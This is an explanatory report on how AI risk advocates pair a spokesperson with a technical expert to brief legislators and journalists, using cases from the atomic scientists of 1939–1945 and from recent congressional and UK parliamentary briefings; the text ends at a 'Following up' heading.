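# Pairing a Spokesperson with a Technical Expert to Communicate AI Risk to Policymakers and the Public

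## What the team model is and why AI risk advocates use it

AI risk advocates try to persuade governments and the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that someone should act before it does. Much of this work consists of short conversations with people who know little about the technology. Some advocates divide the work between two people. The communicator (or spokesperson) obtains the meeting or interview, handles the etiquette and steers the agenda. The technical expert explains how AI systems work and is responsible for the accuracy of the pair's claims. Similar arrangements predate AI risk advocacy. The physicists who wanted to warn President Roosevelt about uranium in 1939 also needed someone else to deliver their letter.

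The "team model" is a practice that nobody seems to have proposed in print under that name. The closest thing to a proposal is a few lines by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank. In an FAQ to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he suggests that technical researchers enter policy work alongside "people with experience in institutional engagement who may have less technical knowledge". He says researchers who switch to advocacy often do very well on the right team, but he gives no figures and no comparison with researchers who switched alone. He also warns readers that his own organisation does this kind of work.

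### The four tasks

The pair has four tasks to divide:

- Access is the ability to get a hearing from a decision-maker or a journalist, whether through a friend's introduction or a cold email that somebody answers.
- Etiquette covers the manners of the place: whom to address, how long to talk, how to follow up.
- Agenda means deciding what the meeting is about and bringing it round to the ask, the specific action that the advocates want. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide*, written for volunteers of a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, recommends an ask even when there is no bill to support. The volunteer can request that the member of Congress make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it.
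- Substance is the technical content. It includes telling the listener when a view goes beyond what anyone has observed or established (a speculative label).

The communicator handles access, etiquette and the agenda, and the expert handles the substance. The expert is there partly to prevent distortion, which is when a non-expert changes the meaning or strength of a technical claim in passing it on.

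In practice, agenda and substance are hard to separate. A question such as "how do we regulate without losing to China?" is partly about chips and training runs and partly about politics, and either member of the pair could reasonably start answering it. Deciding what to ask policymakers for also takes both people. The communicator can judge whether an office might sponsor a bill, but the technical expert has to judge whether the bill would have any effect.

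In this report, "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The "extinction statement" is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published in 2023 with a list of prominent signatories. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Who the advocates are talking to

Legislators sponsor and vote on bills, but an outsider usually meets their staffers, who filter information for them and often draft policy. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is one of the few detailed public accounts of such meetings. In it, hath interviews Orpheus (both are forum names), who held the meetings while working on projects at CAIS. Orpheus ranks the staff of a congressional office by influence, from the chief of staff down through the legislative director, legislative assistant and legislative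 correspondent to the interns and fellows. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents. His 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023 led to introductions to two members of Congress.

Executive branch officials can move faster than Congress, but a big change such as a new agency or a licensing regime for AI often needs legislation. Journalists matter because they explain policy to everyone else. Segerie thinks the people to reach are the roughly 100 worldwide who set direction and about 1,000 around them, including staffers, cabinet advisers and top journalists. He estimates that most of these people have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, an impression he formed over two years of meetings, mainly in Europe and in international institutions. The general public matters because if voters care about AI, doing nothing hurts politicians politically.

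### Two kinds of ignorance

The team model is meant to pair people who each have what the other lacks. People on the political side lack technical knowledge. Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staffers who come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". In 2023, staffers asked Orpheus what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

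Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. The office produced some 750 reports over 23 years. Company briefings now fill much of that gap. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year and Google $16.5 million, compared with $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together, though not all of it went on AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute says legislators need a "broker" who can help them see what others are not telling them. An advocate's technical expert only partly fits that description, because the expert may well know things that a company's lobbyist would leave out but is also asking legislators for something.

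Technical experts tend to lack political contacts and practice at pitching. When Orpheus asked around among people working on AI governance in early 2023, the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. A full-time lobbyist can repeat a pitch until it works, watch which version changes a politician's expression, and pay for a directory of staffers sorted by committee. A researcher who flies in for a few days gets perhaps two or three tries before policymakers move on to another subject. Some advocates add that researchers are also less suited to the work by temperament, since people who chose a career of reading and writing alone seldom enjoy networking with strangers.

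This may not be enough to justify sending two people. Segerie himself thinks that advocacy takes less skill than people assume and that researchers can learn it. Orpheus, for example, had done little policy work beyond student politics. He prepared by reading books about Congress, questioning people with experience and rehearsing with policymakers he already knew. If one person can learn the manners in a few weeks, sending a pair takes twice the staff time for a modest gain. The case for pairing is stronger when access depends on years of acquaintance, or when only a specialist could answer the questions on the spot.

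### Soloists, letters and hosts

A lone expert does all four tasks. Nate Soares describes a dinner roughly like this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares can't name the official, and one dinner is weak evidence, but in this case an expert already had access and the more diplomatic guests misjudged their listener by being cautious.

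A lone advocate has the opposite difficulty and usually relies on cited authority, meaning support from named experts who are not in the room. PauseAI tells its volunteers to appeal to expert opinion and to stress that some of the world's leading experts share the concern. This can show that the concern is respectable. But if the staffer then asks why those experts are worried, and how a program that predicts text could escape anyone's control, the volunteer has to answer alone.

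A signed letter is the purest form of cited authority. It reaches thousands of readers but gives them no way to ask questions. It also works well alongside meetings. After the extinction statement came out, Orpheus mentioned it when introducing himself. He had helped draft it and expected little of it, but he came to think that his contribution to one good sentence did over a hundred times more than many of his other projects.

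In a looser version of the team model, an organisation with contacts acts as host. A commenter on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* describes events that bring researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with policymakers and with journalists from outlets such as TIME and the Economist. The host provides access and leaves the substance to the researchers, but nobody has to steer the conversation towards a specific request. ControlAI, a campaign group, sent two staff to most of its briefings of more than 70 UK parliamentarians, as García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, but two people can share a briefing in many ways without dividing it between a spokesperson and a technical expert.

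### From wariness to lobbying

Before 2023, much of the field would have considered this a bad idea. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that AI safety work traditionally "excluded the public by design". The September 2022 essay *Alignment is hard, communicating that is harder* describes a rough consensus within effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, that blunt public talk about AI risk would cause "social havoc".

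The disagreement became public that year on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. A user wanted a favourite streamer to look into AI safety but had nobody to refer him to, and asked whether the field had a public face. The user planned to find a representative with enough standing to be credible and get that person into conversations with minor internet celebrities. The user thought this could fail if the advocate seemed unhinged or unlikable, explained AI safety badly, or could not respond to criticism. The plan relied on one person for both manner and substance.

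The main critic replied that nobody had shown how awareness would help. Public pressure is imprecise, and even "slow down" leaves open what to slow, where and how. Awareness is also hard to reverse. More attention might bring in more money, but the critic argued that it could also make good projects harder to find. Suppose 20 people are qualified to judge grant applications. If they receive 200 applications, of which 20 are promising, they may find most of the good ones. If publicity brings 2,000 applications, of which 40 are promising, the share worth funding drops from 10% to 2%, and the same 20 people may find fewer. Worse, the critic said, listeners could take in how powerful AI could become, ignore the warning and start building it, and the critic cited the games programmer John Carmack as an example. Another participant pointed out that Carmack's interest began when Sam Altman tried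 to recruit him to OpenAI, which makes him poor evidence about safety campaigning.

Others argued that public controversy can hinder regulation. They pointed out that the Obama administration cut mercury emissions with little public attention but made little headway on carbon dioxide, which was widely debated. The original poster thought they had cause and effect backwards, and that carbon became controversial because regulating it hurts so many businesses and people.

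The argument in favour was simpler. If more people hear about the problem, someone with money or talent is more likely to be among them, and money and status will help with whatever plan the researchers eventually choose. A participant who already did public outreach added that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others had been warning about AI for years without changing public opinion much. This suggests that a clumsy first article would do little lasting harm, though the same participant admitted that it would probably do little good either.

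Almost everyone in the thread was reasoning from analogy. Segerie recalls a similar dispute in 2022 over a proposal that more people should work on buying time instead of on technical research. The prevailing answer was that poor outreach backfires, and that people would do it poorly. Segerie thinks that answer was reasonable given what anyone knew then. But in December 2022, Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that trying to prevent the building of dangerous machines was an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration.

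OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, and over the following months the question became practical. Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people in governance before going to Washington. Most called the idea important and neglected but confusing, and one prominent figure told him not to go. He expected staffers to laugh at extinction as science fiction. Most didn't, though he notes that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so their friendliness is weak evidence. At the start of 2024 MIRI, which had spent most of the previous decade on technical research, made policy and communications its top focus. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it did so because its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier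 development.

### How many advocates there are

Advocates often support the call for more outreach by citing the ratio of researchers to advocates in US AI governance. Segerie uses a figure of about 3.6 to 1, and the other figure in circulation is about 3 to 1. Both come from one count that Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made in 2025, so they are not independent estimates.

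He sorted staff by job title, using organisations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations staff, communications directors and people in similar roles as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to the work they supported. This gave 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to 1. The lower figure allows for researchers who also brief policymakers. If 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and were half as effective at it as professionals, the research total would fall by 20 and the advocacy total would rise by 10. The ratio would then be roughly 180 to 65, a little under 3 to 1.

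The ratio depends somewhat on who is counted. Green-Lowe left out the ten people at his own organisation and the 22 at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Adding all ten of his colleagues as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, while instead adding Epoch's staff as researchers would raise it to 4.0. He kept the list private, though he offered to consider requests to see it. He was also arguing for more advocacy funding after most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down. Even so, many people would have to be misclassified to bring the ratio from 3.6 down to parity, so the count is decent evidence that paid jobs in the field tilt heavily towards research.

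People disagree about whether they should. Green-Lowe argues that support staff are useful in proportion to the size of the core team, so one surveyor greatly helps a thousand builders but is nearly useless to two. He considers advocates the core team and researchers the support staff. Segerie would like closer to one advocate per researcher, maybe even three. Someone who still believes, as the critic on the forum did in 2022, that the field hasn't worked out what to ask for will treat researchers as the core team and draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

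The count is limited evidence about pairs. It excludes technical alignment researchers, who are the obvious candidates for the expert role. Many of the researchers it does include write about laws and institutions, and would struggle as much as the communicator if a staffer asked how a language model works.

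## Atomic scientists and their intermediaries, 1939 to 1945

Physicists made three well-recorded attempts to influence political leaders on atomic weapons. In 1939 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, and Albert Einstein sent a letter to President Roosevelt through the economist Alexander Sachs. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went to see Winston Churchill. In 1945 Szilárd visited James Byrnes, who was about to become US secretary of state. Only the approach through Sachs had a communicator who stayed with the case after the introduction, and only that one got roughly what the physicists wanted, so Sachs may have made the difference.

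Much of the detail comes from Szilárd's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his wife and a co-editor transcribed from tapes recorded around 1960. He reports whole conversations from fifteen or twenty years earlier, so the dialogue is probably approximate.

### Why the physicists wanted a go-between

In January 1939 Szilárd learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a machine or a bomb. In March he and a colleague detected these neutrons.

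The physicists first approached the government without an intermediary. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, telephoned a senior official at the Navy Department, and the next day Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate who had recently left Fascist Italy, went to Washington to explain uranium to a Navy committee. Fermi spoke cautiously, and the only result was that a Navy adviser called an acquaintance to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilárd asked the same adviser for research money, and the adviser replied that the Navy had almost no way to provide it.

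The physicists could get a hearing but did not know how to use it. Their next plan was to keep Belgium from selling Congolese uranium to Germany, and they thought of Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction until they explained it. He preferred to write to a Belgian cabinet minister, and Wigner insisted on giving the State Department two weeks to object. Szilárd later called the group "green" for this. Uneasy about the plan, Szilárd consulted Gustav Stolper, a refugee who had sat in the German parliament, and Stolper sent him to Sachs.

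Sachs worked for the Lehman Corporation, an investment company, and had served in Roosevelt's New Deal. He told Szilárd that it was no use going to departments and agencies, but that if Einstein wrote to the President, he would deliver the letter himself. Sachs therefore changed the letter's addressee, and he seems to have influenced its text as well, since Not Even Past, a history site, counts two further drafts after Szilárd's discussions with him.

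Einstein's contribution was mainly his name. The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) explains that he was famous and already knew the Roosevelts personally. Szilárd drafted the letter in a long and a short version because nobody knew how much the President would read about uranium, and Einstein chose the long one.

The letter, dated 2 August 1939, separates what the physicists were fairly sure of from what they were guessing. Szilárd wrote that it was "almost certain" that someone could soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. Bombs were "conceivable – though much less certain". A bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but such bombs might be too heavy for an aeroplane. Szilárd also reported that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines, and that a Berlin institute with a link to a senior German official was repeating some of the American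 work.

Some of these qualifications were later lost. After the war, Sachs testified to a Senate committee about the letter. According to JTA's *Einstein revealed as prime mover in development of atomic bomb*, a news agency report of the hearing, Einstein told Roosevelt that the Germans "had made considerable progress". This is a much stronger claim than the one in the letter, and either Sachs or the reporter may have distorted it. The report also presents Einstein as the first scientist to see what the atom might mean for the United States, which is unfair to Szilárd.

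### Sachs at the White House

Sachs had the letter by mid-August and delivered it on 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) says he waited until he could secure a meeting because he worried that Roosevelt might overlook or misunderstand it. The Nuclear Museum adds that the outbreak of war made a meeting impossible in August and September. The physicists in New York couldn't tell whether Sachs was waiting for a good opportunity or was unable to help. Szilárd, Wigner and their colleague Edward Teller decided to give him two more weeks and then find another channel.

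Sachs insisted on speaking to the President in person because he thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink" and would take in more by ear. It isn't clear how much of Einstein's text Roosevelt heard. According to the Library of Congress, Sachs read the letter aloud and added his own comments on the German danger, but according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history, he read from a cover letter he had written himself. Sachs later claimed that the first conversation failed. He came back for breakfast the next morning and told Roosevelt a story that involved no physics but may have persuaded him: Napoleon had turned away an inventor who offered him steamships for an invasion of England.

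Roosevelt told his military aide, "This requires action." On 19 October 1939, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board with Army and Navy representatives and that Sachs would work with it (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*).

### The first Uranium Committee meeting

The board met on 21 October. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, lists Sachs among those present, but in Szilárd's account the physicists made the case. Szilárd spoke first, then Wigner, then Teller. They had agreed not to ask for money. They wanted the government's approval, which they would then take to private foundations.

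Teller upset this plan by accident. After speaking for himself, he passed on the opinion of an absent physicist, Merle Tuve, that it would be impossible to spend more than $15,000 on the research. (According to the Nuclear Museum, Teller was representing Fermi, who was staying away because of a dispute with the Navy.) Because Teller had mentioned money, the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilárd said $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 with further experiments.

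Adamson then explained at length that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself, and that morale wins wars anyway. Wigner, the most polite of the three, interrupted to say that this was very interesting, because he had always supposed the Army needed so much money for weapons. If weapons didn't matter, he said, perhaps someone should cut its budget. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000. This was the government's first promise of money for the research, made after a technical expert's joke and in answer to a request the experts had not meant to make.

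The committee's report of 1 November mentioned a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The $6,000, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls a cautious first step, did not arrive until spring 1940. Szilárd had assumed that the neutrons would be enough to interest people. He recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until spring 1940.

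Sachs helped Szilárd again in 1940. Szilárd proposed to publish his calculations unless the government acted, Einstein wrote to Sachs about it, and Sachs wrote to Roosevelt, who suggested another meeting. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, told Sachs that he didn't think Szilárd and Fermi should attend because the subject was secret. Sachs lost his temper and asked why the committee should exclude the people who had produced the figures. Sachs and Briggs had been discussing different meetings, but Szilárd and Fermi did get to attend. Sachs's acquaintance with the President did not help in June, however, when Briggs dissolved a technical advisory group that included both scientists. Briggs feared a congressional investigation if a large sum was wasted on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens.

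It is doubtful that any of this led to the atomic bomb. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian disputes the usual account, in which the letter led directly to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He dates the turning point to 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. Briggs didn't share their report with his colleagues. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to it and convinced Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American defence research, who took over the uranium work and sped it up. Wellerstein suspects that a similar committee would have formed without the letter, though he calls this speculative and allows that the committee may have kept some scientists from moving to other war work.

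MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's case study of Szilárd, likewise concludes that the letter alerted Roosevelt but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Sachs did what an advocate's communicator is supposed to do, but only the committee and $6,000 can safely be credited to his efforts.

### Bohr and Churchill

By 1944, work on the bomb was well under way, and Bohr was worried about what would follow. As Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data, Bohr wanted international control of nuclear weapons after the war. He argued that if countries exchanged scientific information freely, none could run a secret arms race.

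Bohr had excellent introductions. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described his ideas to Roosevelt in March 1944, and Roosevelt suggested that Bohr try them on Churchill. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, also encouraged him. Churchill kept him waiting for five weeks, then gave him half of the promised hour on 16 May. The evidence for these details is weaker than for 1939, because they come from a personal newsletter, johnw's *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*, and a user-written article, h2g2's *Bohr and the Bomb*. According to h2g2, Bohr became very diffident again in the meeting.

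Bohr wrote to Churchill six days after their half-hour meeting. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he thanked Churchill for permission to send his impressions and praised the project's scale and success and the harmony between British and American scientists. He seems to have left until last the competition that nuclear weapons might bring. A communicator would probably have told him to put that first, especially given how the meeting had gone.

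Wellerstein judges that Bohr had no effect on Churchill and some success with Roosevelt. Bohr had much more influence on the scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, including Robert Oppenheimer, who later contributed to an American proposal for international control that closely followed Bohr's thinking. But Bohr might have failed to persuade Churchill even if he had spoken fluently for half an hour, because he was asking a wartime leader to plan for giving up the secrecy around a weapon that his own side had not finished building.

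### Szilárd and Byrnes

In spring 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilárd no longer saw a purpose for the bomb. He wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt that using it might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Einstein again wrote a letter of introduction, although secrecy rules prevented Szilárd from telling him what the memorandum was about. Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to see Szilárd on 8 May, but her husband died on 12 April, and Szilárd knew nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project as large as the bomb project must employ someone from Kansas City, Truman's home area, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House.

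Truman's appointments secretary admitted that he had been suspicious of the Kansas City route until he read the memorandum. He sent Szilárd on to Byrnes in South Carolina. Szilárd took the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, associate director of the project's Chicago laboratory, but nobody whose job was to manage the conversation. They did not know why Truman had chosen Byrnes and wondered whether he would run atomic research after the war. Byrnes showed no interest when they raised the future of that research, because he was going to the State Department instead. Someone with better contacts in Washington might have found that out beforehand.

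Szilárd handled the technical part competently. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had told Byrnes that Russia had no uranium. Szilárd answered that low-grade ore would be enough for a bomb and that nobody could responsibly rule out large deposits of it in Russia.

The political part went badly. Byrnes said that Congress would want to see something for the $2 billion it had spent. He also thought that American military power would make the Russians easier to deal with, and he reminded Szilárd that he came from Hungary and presumably didn't want Russian troops to stay there. Szilárd found this absurd. He was worried about a war that might destroy both countries and was "not disposed at this point to worry about what would happen to Hungary". A good communicator might have noticed that Byrnes was looking for common ground. Szilárd later conceded one of the points he had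 resisted. He decided that keeping the bomb secret would have served no purpose, because a government makes policy only under pressure and a secret creates no pressure.

This account of the conversation is Szilárd's. He left as depressed as he had ever been. The Army accused him of a serious security breach for handing Byrnes a secret document. To calm things down, his superior Arthur Compton set up a committee of Chicago scientists to consider whether and how the United States should use the bomb. The committee advised, without success, against a surprise attack on a Japanese city.

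In July Szilárd tried to use the authority of many scientists in a petition to Truman. Seventy signed the final version, but some would sign only if it went through official channels, and he gave in. Compton passed the petition to a colonel, who passed it to Groves, an intermediary who opposed it. According to two journalists whom Szilárd's editors cite, Groves kept it for a week before sending it to the War Department, and Truman never saw it.

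### Did the intermediary make the difference?

Szilárd was the expert in two further episodes. On 16 October 1939, five days before the committee meeting, he asked the chemical company Union Carbide to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. The financier Lewis Strauss had arranged the appointment, but the company was expecting Fermi. Its director of research asked about practical applications, and Szilárd said it was too early to tell. The company later offered to sell him the graphite.

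In autumn 1945 Szilárd fought the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to control atomic energy and hoped to pass without much debate. He and another physicist, Edward Condon, took advice from Bob Lamb, who handled legislation for a federation of trade unions and knew Congress very well. Lamb read the bill, chose a sympathetic congressman on the committee considering it, and sent the physicists to explain the problem to him. That evening Lamb told them they had convinced the congressman. The committee's chairman was unimpressed, but public pressure forced him to reopen the hearings for a day, and the bill never reached the floor of the House. Szilárd thought that he and Condon could probably have done very little without Lamb.

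| Approach | Access | Agenda | Substance | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1939 | Sachs | Sachs, then the physicists | Szilárd, Wigner, Teller | Official support for uranium research | A committee and $6,000 |
| Union Carbide, 1939 | Strauss | Szilárd | Szilárd | A loan of graphite | An offer to sell it |
| Churchill, 1944 | Frankfurter, Halifax | Bohr, in half the promised time | Bohr | International control after the war | No effect on Churchill |
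| Byrnes, 1945 | A contact in Kansas City | Largely Byrnes | Szilárd, Urey, Bartky | Restraint in testing and using the bomb | Nothing from Byrnes |
| May–Johnson bill, 1945 | Lamb | Lamb | Szilárd, Condon | Stop the bill | The bill stalled |

Only the two approaches in which the communicator stayed involved worked, but their requests were also easier to grant. Sachs wanted the President to appoint someone and spend very little, and Lamb wanted Congress to do nothing. Bohr and Szilárd were asking governments to give up an advantage that had taken years of work and, by 1945, $2 billion.

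The listeners and circumstances also differed. Roosevelt knew both Sachs and Einstein, and Wellerstein believes that advisers were already steering him towards coordinating fission research. In October 1939 Germany had just conquered half of Poland, so a warning about German weapons was timely. By the time Szilárd met Byrnes, Germany was no longer a reason to build the bomb, and Byrnes was thinking about the Russians. In the fight over the May–Johnson bill, Lamb had support beyond the two physicists, because scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had organised against the bill and newspapers had taken up the story.

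Szilárd put nearly the same request to Union Carbide and to the Army in the same week, which is the nearest thing to a fair comparison. It gives little support for using a communicator, since Union Carbide declined even though Strauss had got Szilárd the appointment. The Army's representative was also sceptical, but he sat on a committee that the President had just created, which gave him a reason to say yes that a company spending its shareholders' money didn't have.

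These cases are also subject to selection bias. People remember Sachs because the bomb worked, while an economist who carried an equally good letter about something that came to nothing would be hard to find in an archive. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, suggests reading it as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

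In 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant spurred the American programme by persuading Bush, who could follow the technical argument and had the authority to act on it. This episode doesn't fit the team model at all, because the emissary was himself an expert. Bohr, too, did best with other scientists. An expert may not need a communicator if somebody with power already understands the subject, but few legislators could assess a claim about AI as Bush could assess one about uranium.

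## Getting the meeting: access, etiquette and the agenda

Alexander Sachs could hand a letter to the President because he knew him. Most AI risk advocates know nobody in government, so the communicator usually starts by writing to strangers. This works fairly well for getting meetings, but it is much less clear that the meetings change policy.

### The first email

Orpheus got his 50 to 70 meetings of May and June 2023 by email. He began with cold emails to congressional offices, planning to hold a few meetings and see how they went. They seemed to go well, so he sent a mass email to staffers who handle technology policy. In it, he said he was at CAIS, described the organization in a line or two, and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a consultation on AI accountability by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

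The consultation closed on 6 June, which gave him an excuse to write at that moment, and it let him ask staffers for their opinion of his ideas before he asked them to do anything. The number of replies impressed him, though he gives no response rate. He doubts that he could have had so many meetings on another subject. AI was suddenly important and few offices had settled views on it, so the timing may explain his success more than the email does.

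A field experiment better shows how often a cold email on an ordinary subject leads to a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In summer 2013, CREDO emailed 191 offices to request a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members. It followed up once if an office hadn't replied within three working days. Of the offices that received the standard email, which called the visitors "local constituents", 43% agreed to a meeting, but only 2.4% offered one with the member of Congress. Those that agreed mostly offered a legislative assistant or someone from the district office.

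An advocate who writes to enough offices will therefore probably get a meeting. But CREDO was offering meetings with constituents, whom members of Congress have an obvious reason to please. A researcher from another state doesn't have that advantage unless the communicator brings a local voter.

### Choosing the office and the staffer

If advocates only want lawmakers to know about AI risk, almost any office is worth a visit. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* proposes visiting all of them. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who wrote it, run ControlAI, which wants an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They say that with $50 million a year, ControlAI could employ about 18 full-time advocates for Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months.

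Once there is a bill, the choice of office matters more, because a bill normally has to get through the committee that covers its subject before the full chamber votes. A supportive member who isn't on that committee can cosponsor the bill but may not be able to get it a hearing.

Job titles are only a rough guide to who matters inside an office. Somebody told Orpheus that each office is its own start-up, run however the member likes. In some offices, the person the member trusts on a subject is an intern or a fellow. Staffers at about 10% of the offices he visited told him that the member was very interested in AI and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a core part in someone else's. Most of the others had no capacity or wish to take the lead. An outsider can't easily tell these offices apart in advance, so it helps to let the staffer talk. In some of Orpheus's best meetings, he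 learned what the office was already working on.

Staffers are less of a barrier in the UK. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 first briefings she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. She briefed the parliamentarian directly in 126 of them and only staffers in the other 14. This may be partly because British parliamentarians have small teams, often of two to five people.

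### Manners

Orpheus recommends bringing business cards, which people in Washington seem to love. García Martínez recommends wearing a suit and carrying a toothbrush in case coriander gets stuck in your teeth. She also suggests thinking about what is in your bag, because she once saw a visitor to Parliament delayed for his meeting when a security guard found a can of chickpeas in his.

García Martínez now accepts when an MP offers her coffee, because of a short meeting she and a colleague had with an MP and a staffer. The meeting was already starting late when the MP offered to fetch coffee. García Martínez looked at the queue and declined, but her colleague asked for a black americano, and the MP queued for five minutes while García Martínez worried about the time. Her colleague explained afterwards that people who have time only for their talking points look like salespeople who will leave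 once they have what they want.

She also thinks that competence earns more trust than confidence, since everyone who lobbies an MP sounds confident. A competent visitor knows their subject in detail, is open about how certain they are, and admits when a question is outside their subject. This works well in a pair, because a communicator who says "this isn't my area" can turn to the technical expert.

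Nobody has tested these rules, and García Martínez doesn't report whether the MP who queued for coffee went on to support the campaign. A technical expert could learn most of the rules, such as those about suits and business cards, in an afternoon. Judging when to abandon the timetable for a coffee is harder. García Martínez compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, which she has read about and watched a lot without learning to serve. If she is right that the skill comes from repetition, it makes sense for the person who briefs lawmakers every week to manage the conversation, even if the researcher also knows the etiquette.

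### What to bring and what to ask for

Orpheus would now bring more printed material and keep it shorter. His consultation response ran to over 20 pages, which he wishes he had cut heavily. Halfway through his stay he started carrying a single printed page that explained what CAIS is and summarised his regulatory ideas. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres uses two documents, a four-page briefing to leave with the office and a one-page cheat sheet for the speaker. The briefing includes the extinction statement, quotations from chief executives, polling, examples of AI systems misbehaving and a policy proposal. The technical expert should probably check any document left with the office more carefully than anything the pair plans to say, since staffers may pass it on and nobody will be there to correct it.

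Many staffers asked Orpheus whether he had draft legislation, usually a short bill for the licensing regime he was describing in his consultation response. He had none, and he thinks offices take visitors more seriously when they have a draft. A commenter on his account, who had also worked on AI policy in Washington, adds that offices get annoyed when someone brings them an unfamiliar problem and expects them to think of the solution, and that they would rather have a draft they can rewrite or throw away. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress until 2025, did write drafts. Its most ambitious one would have set up a licensing regime with independent auditors, and smaller ones covered whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced models.

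ControlAI makes a smaller request. At the end of each briefing, its staff ask the lawmaker to publicly support a campaign statement. Lawmakers can agree to this on the spot, and Miotti and colleagues like it because they can count the signatures. García Martínez now mentions the next steps earlier in the briefing, after a parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what he or she could do about the problem.

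She also advises advocates to decide beforehand what they would give up. An advocate who prefers a carbon tax but would accept a trading scheme, for example, shouldn't lose a supporter over the difference. A pair has to settle this together before the meeting, or the expert may defend a detail that the communicator was about to concede. The physicists of 1939 had agreed on their request before they met the Uranium Committee, though the agreement broke down when Teller made a remark about money.

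In a later review of his own advice, Orpheus changed his mind about the agenda. In 2023 he had told staffers that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, with loss of control as one of several. He now thinks Washington has accepted that AI matters for security, and that advocates should explain specific dangers and make specific requests, such as a memo asking one agency to do one thing. He also thinks they should argue from American interests. As he understands it, Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure the United States gets it first, so advocates have to explain why that would not work for AI. He finds that foreign organisations in particular tend to talk about what is good for humanity, which is not how US officials will judge a proposal.

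He also warns against assuming you know what Republicans or Democrats think, because both parties are split on AI. García Martínez found something similar in Britain. She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel different from each other, but party mattered less than personal factors, such as whether the politician had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology.

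### Following up

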